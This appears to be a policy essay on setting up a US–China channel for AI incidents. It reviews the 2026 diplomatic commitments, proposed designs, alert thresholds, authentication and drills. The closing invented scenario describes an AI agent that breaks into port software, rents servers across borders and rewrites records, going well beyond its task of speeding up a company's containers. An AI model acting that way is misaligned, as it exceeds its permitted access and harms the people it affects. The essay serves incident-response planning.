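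Governments could get these benefits without exchanging secrets. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it judged that the results were not worth the expense, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

Sceptics can point out that the participants in the American programme were on the same side, and most left even though taking part was free. Rivals would have even less reason to keep contributing. A government could send thousands of true but trivial records, withhold the important ones and cite the total as proof that it was cooperating. As the American figures show, one contributor can easily make a weak exchange look healthy. Like any early message, a record could also reveal to an attacker what the victim had found.

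These are good reasons to keep the channel small, but they don't justify having none. Two rivals could exchange only receipts, corrections and facts about attacks that the attacker already knows the victim has noticed. A dishonest government would then learn little and could cause little harm, provided nobody blocked anything automatically on its word. Such a channel would not help against quiet espionage, because neither side would report what it had found. In the port's case, it would deliver the server's address to the neighbour within minutes and return a signed receipt. The neighbour could still choose to ignore the warning, but it could not later claim that the warning never arrived.

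## Setting up and testing a channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China promised to set up a channel that could carry a warning like the port's. They have published very little about how it will work, and officials may still be deciding.

### From Mythos to a promise

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks did not survive the change of government in Washington, mainly because of who had staffed them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

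Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that Trump and President Xi had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups to begin within four to eight weeks. The first dialogue took place about four months later.

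The plans were still unsettled in early September. Reuters reported that AI talks would take place mid-month, but a White House official denied that any were planned. According to TNW, the Americans wanted AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could stop AI-linked attacks from spreading. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research chief, was separately pushing for real-time joint monitoring of AI agents.

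On 20 September, after a weekend of talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

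Xi was then in Washington on a state visit. The White House published its summary of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

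| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are closer than Lonergan's comparison suggested, because this Chinese list omits the phrase about "misuse and abuse". "Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but an official looking for a reason not to call could argue that an agent running on a small downloaded model is not SI. The two governments should therefore settle the term in writing.

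The two militaries also agreed separately to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained how a military call would relate to an AI notice about the same incident.

### What exists in December

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that Washington and Beijing had agreed to create a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

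Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump spoke against global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither the Xinhua article nor the AsiaOne article mentioned the dialogue or the channel.

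There appears to be no public report in English that the November exchange took place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted their talks around the summit as the exchange, much as they held the first dialogue as part of trade talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far, the United States and China have only promised to create the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps seven weeks later and could not establish who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent has said warnings should be prompt, but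 neither government has published a deadline for replying to one.

### The designs on offer

Researchers and one senator have suggested ways to fill these gaps. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes two agreements based on American–Soviet ones. Under the first, American and Chinese leaders would set up a hotline like the one of 1963 or explicitly agree to discuss AI on an existing line. The second, modelled on the 1971 accord on nuclear accidents, would cover AI incidents and could require notice of major training runs or new AI-enabled military systems.

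Ruhl imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military calling to explain that the drone's actions are unintended. A hotline suits this case well because the caller knows whose machine it is. In Ruhl's other example, China learns that an AI system in a third country is trying to break into critical infrastructure, and China and the United States have only minutes to work together. A line between leaders seems less suitable here because neither president could say which servers to disconnect.

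Elmgren and Koh, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, would place the channel with civilian agencies. They identify four weaknesses in the existing links:

- Speed: the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.
- Expertise: the people on the line may not understand an AI incident well enough to judge its significance.
- Protocols: the governments have no shared definitions or procedures.
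- Resilience: political disputes have put the links out of use, as the unanswered calls to Beijing showed.

Their channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts, excluding attribution, intelligence and disputes over AI policy. Staff would exchange routine messages to keep it in working order. Other mechanisms would handle "clearly adversarial" incidents that analysts had attributed to a state.

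Those limits make the channel easier to agree to, but in the first hour the port's official does not know whether the incident is adversarial. A government that suspected its rival might decide that the channel did not apply, and so not use it when a mistaken suspicion could do the most harm. The rule would work better if the governments treated every incident as belonging on the channel until both agreed to move it elsewhere.

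The other IAPS design, by Godek and Elmgren, is a standing dialogue based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Its members would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Subgroups would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian bodies. Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit from attending. A dialogue can't respond to an incident at night, but it could produce the rules and personal contacts that the duty officers need.

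Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure crisis channel with China in October, about two weeks after the two governments had promised one. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) describes it as one part of a six-point framework, which is not yet a bill. The framework's domestic proposals, which include independent audits of advanced models and reporting of serious failures, may matter more to making the channel useful than the hotline proposal itself. Unless companies have some duty to report, a government might have nothing to send because it would not know that a company's agent had malfunctioned.

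### Whether two sentences are enough

Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries share no criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and no understanding of how to respond to one. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, one side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to use it for nuclear accidents until 1971, so a channel can be useful before all its rules are written. But both governments in 1963 knew what a missile launch was, whereas two engineers today could examine the same stalled port and disagree about whether AI was involved. LaRoche's objection is therefore stronger for AI than it would have been for missiles, and a channel opened without any criteria might go unused while each side waited for certainty.

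Brookings researchers expect little for a different reason. Kyle Chan thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could slow even those. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to share methods regularly, with nothing traded in return. They reject industry analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion of a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines because they think the next phase of talks could not deliver it. For urgent events, they propose at most a possible commitment to make contact outside scheduled meetings.

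The presidents promised an incident channel about ten weeks after MacCarthy and Schonander published this advice, so part of it is out of date. The presidents have not agreed on any red lines, though, and the advice about bargaining still looks sound. Elmgren and Koh fear that China might demand concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened. They see signs of this in Xi's calls for AI emergency planning and in China's 2025 emergency response plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

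Other evidence is less encouraging. TNW cites a person familiar with recent talks who thought Chinese leaders were too confident that their internet firewall would protect them. Beijing also wanted to use the September summit to reopen the question of American chip controls. If the channel remains part of the trade consultations, a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt it. Bessent and He were a sensible choice to negotiate the channel because they meet often and have their presidents' attention, but a technical office would be better at running it.

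### What should trigger a notice

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes trivial cases, but it would probably also have excluded OpenAI's access to the Medicare portal and perhaps the break-in at Hugging Face. It also requires the sender to know that an AI system was involved.

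A trigger based on effects would be easier to apply. A government could send an urgent notice when a vital service had failed and the cause might be spreading abroad, even if no one had confirmed that AI was involved. It could also send one when it learned that an AI agent run from its territory was still active in the other country's systems. If the agent had stopped and done no serious harm, a routine notice on the next working day would be enough.

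One threshold for sending notices is not enough. Suppose a needless notice wastes two hours of staff time, and failing to send a needed one adds 400 hours of repair work. Sending a notice then saves time on average whenever the chance that it matters is above 2/400, or 0.5%. But if officials sent every notice that met that threshold, up to 199 in 200 could be needless, and the officers receiving them would soon stop reading carefully. It is therefore better to send such notices in a daily batch and to wake someone only when the chance is much higher, say one in ten.

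The governments should also agree that a government admits nothing by sending a notice, and that receiving one obliges it only to acknowledge the notice. An official who had to clear each notice with lawyers would send few of them in time.

### Who answers and how companies fit in

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, since it already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers, would provide the technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and is close to the political leadership. They think the Cyberspace Administration could also lead, which would connect the channel to technical experts more directly.

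The second option looks better for the first hour, because a foreign ministry that received every notice might hold technical questions until it had a diplomatic position. The desk on each side needs standing permission to acknowledge a notice, put the two CERTs in touch, ask a company to preserve its records, and report that its own country is seeing the same software. Other actions can wait for a senior official.

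The failure of the Geneva talks suggests that the posts should belong to permanent offices rather than to a president's advisers. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military links are more likely to suffer in a political dispute. A civilian desk still needs a military officer on call, because if the armed forces are about to disable a foreign server, the desk must be able to tell them that the other side has just offered a copy of the server's disk.

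Companies should report to their own country's desk and let it deal with the foreign government, apart from warning victims directly. Each large AI developer and cloud company could name an engineer who can be reached at night and has authority to suspend an account and save its logs. CAISI already has agreements with the main American developers about testing models before release, and could add this duty to those agreements.

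The same arrangement would work less well in China, because nearly all its leading models are open for anyone to download, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. A developer may truthfully say it has no record of an attack that used its model, and American officials could mistake that answer for stalling. The Chinese desk should therefore have contacts at companies that rent out servers, and the Americans should ask about the server before they ask about the model.

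### Proving who is calling when networks fail

Call-backs and digital signatures protect against most impostors if the signing keys are kept on offline devices. For voice calls, the two desks could also exchange sealed paper lists of random six-digit numbers at each meeting of the dialogue. The caller would read out the next number, and both officers would cross it off. An impostor who perfectly imitated a colleague's voice would then have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the number on the first try.

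The desks also need a plan for an incident that damages the networks they use. Ruhl recalls that Soviet diplomats in Washington used to send telegrams by messenger, and that Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin could only pray that he would not stop on the way. A modern embassy could use a satellite phone and its own copy of the paper codes. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global system for crisis communications.

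Whatever the equipment, officers should switch to backups automatically and in a set order. If the main link returns no receipt within five minutes, the officer tries the satellite phone. If there is still no contact after another ten minutes, the embassy sends someone to the ministry. The governments should agree in advance to treat a dead line as a fault, because in a crisis each may otherwise assume that the other is refusing to talk.

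### How often to rehearse

Suppose a desk fails to answer one unannounced call in five, perhaps because nobody covers the early morning. Two tests a year, the number the OSCE runs, would have a 64% chance (0.8²) of missing the problem, compared with about 7% (0.8¹²) for 12 tests. Monthly tests at random hours, including weekends and public holidays, would therefore find most such faults within a year with very little effort.

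The desks should record how long it takes to receive an acknowledgement and the first useful answer. They need both times because an automatic receipt will make the first one short even if no one has read the message. Twice a year, they could rehearse a full incident with companies and CERTs, with the main link failing halfway through one of the rehearsals.

Drills cannot show whether Beijing or Washington will let its desk answer during a real dispute. Staff who answered every test in a quiet year could be ordered not to respond in another dispute like the balloon episode. Routine notices about real but minor incidents are a slightly better test, because each one gives the other government a small political reason not to reply.

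### Three days and two ports

In this invented scenario, cranes stop at a container port in California at 02:00 UTC on a Saturday, which is Friday evening local time. An AI agent has entered the software that assigns containers to cranes and is rewriting its records. Twelve minutes later, the same thing happens at a port in Zhejiang, on China's east coast.

The agent rents servers as it goes. It reaches the Californian port through a machine in Guangzhou and the Chinese port through one in Virginia, so each government's first clue points to the other country. Neither government knows that a freight company in a third country started the agent, using a Chinese model it had downloaded. The table assumes that the AI incident channel has been promised but not yet set up.

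| Time | What happens | What existing channels deliver | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Cranes stop in California | Nothing, and the technicians need nothing yet | They don't: only the port can disconnect its machines |
| Minute 12 | Cranes stop in Zhejiang | Nothing | Neither government knows that the other has a victim |
| Minute 30 | American technicians find the Guangzhou address | The American CERT emails its Chinese counterpart | The sender cannot tell whether anyone has read it |
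| Hour 1 | The Pentagon asks for a call | The defence link's 48-hour notice period begins | The earliest call is at hour 49 |
| Hour 3 | A shipping line that uses both ports notices matching failures | Nothing official, but the company tells both ports | Governments learn the most important fact from a customer |
| Hour 6 | American media report a Guangzhou server and a Chinese model, while Chinese media report a server in Virginia | The presidents' phone link is available | Beijing may not take a call that sounds like a complaint |
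| Hour 14 | The company that owns the Virginia server traces the account to a stolen bank card | American police get the company's records | No agreed route exists for passing them quickly to China |
| Hour 24 | Both ports have contained the agent but are still repairing records | An acknowledgement of the email, with luck | It does not say who rented the Guangzhou server |
| Day 2 | Chinese investigators find the agent's original task on the Guangzhou disk | The UN directory may list an office in the freight company's country | Washington has no reason yet to believe an account of a disk it has not seen |
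| Day 3 | The company says it only asked the agent to move its containers up the queue | The defence link can carry a call, and CERTs can compare evidence | The call comes after the most dangerous day, and the company may be lying |

A working AI incident channel would make the biggest difference in the first hour. At minute 30, the American desk would send an urgent notice that a vital service had failed, without waiting to learn whether AI was involved. The notice would include the facts expected in any first notice, but no accusations. A server in Beijing would return a receipt within seconds. If the duty officer there had permission to report matching software, both governments could know by minute 45 that they were victims of the same incident.

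This would make the Americans much less suspicious of China. Suppose analysts put the chance that China was behind the attack at 50%, or odds of one to one. They think there is a 10% chance that the same software would have stopped China's own port if China was behind the attack, whether by accident or as a disguise, and a 50% chance if it was not. The odds fall to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, or a chance of about 17%. Before relying on the report, the Americans should confirm it with the shipping line, which has ships waiting outside Zhejiang.

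But Chinese officials might not want to tell a rival that one of their ports had stopped. They could reveal less by sending only the software's fingerprint and the time it arrived. If the desk had to wait for the leadership's approval even to send that, Washington would receive only an acknowledgment, and its first real information would still come from the shipping line's call at hour 3.

Hour 6 is the most dangerous point. American politicians now have a Chinese address and a Chinese model, and some want the military to disable the Guangzhou server. Disabling it would destroy the disk on which investigators later find the agent's task, along with the best evidence that China did not send the agent. With a working channel, the American desk could ask China to disconnect the server and copy its disk, and could send the Virginia records in return. Spokespeople in both capitals could also announce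 that the two governments were investigating the same software and had not attributed it to anyone.

On day 2, a purely bilateral channel is not enough because the operator is in a third country. Elmgren and Koh want to limit the channel to the United States and China because those two countries lead in AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. In this case, one desk has to bring in the third country's CERT, preferably with a request that both governments have approved, so that that country's police do not receive two conflicting accounts.

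By the end of day 3, the cranes are working and the governments have the company's explanation, a copy of the disk and the payment records. They still need to find out whether the company knew the agent would break in and whether someone else paid the company to take the risk, which may take months. Meanwhile, the two desks can compare their logs of who called whom and when, starting with the 33 minutes between the second port's failure and the earliest moment either government could have known that both ports had failed.
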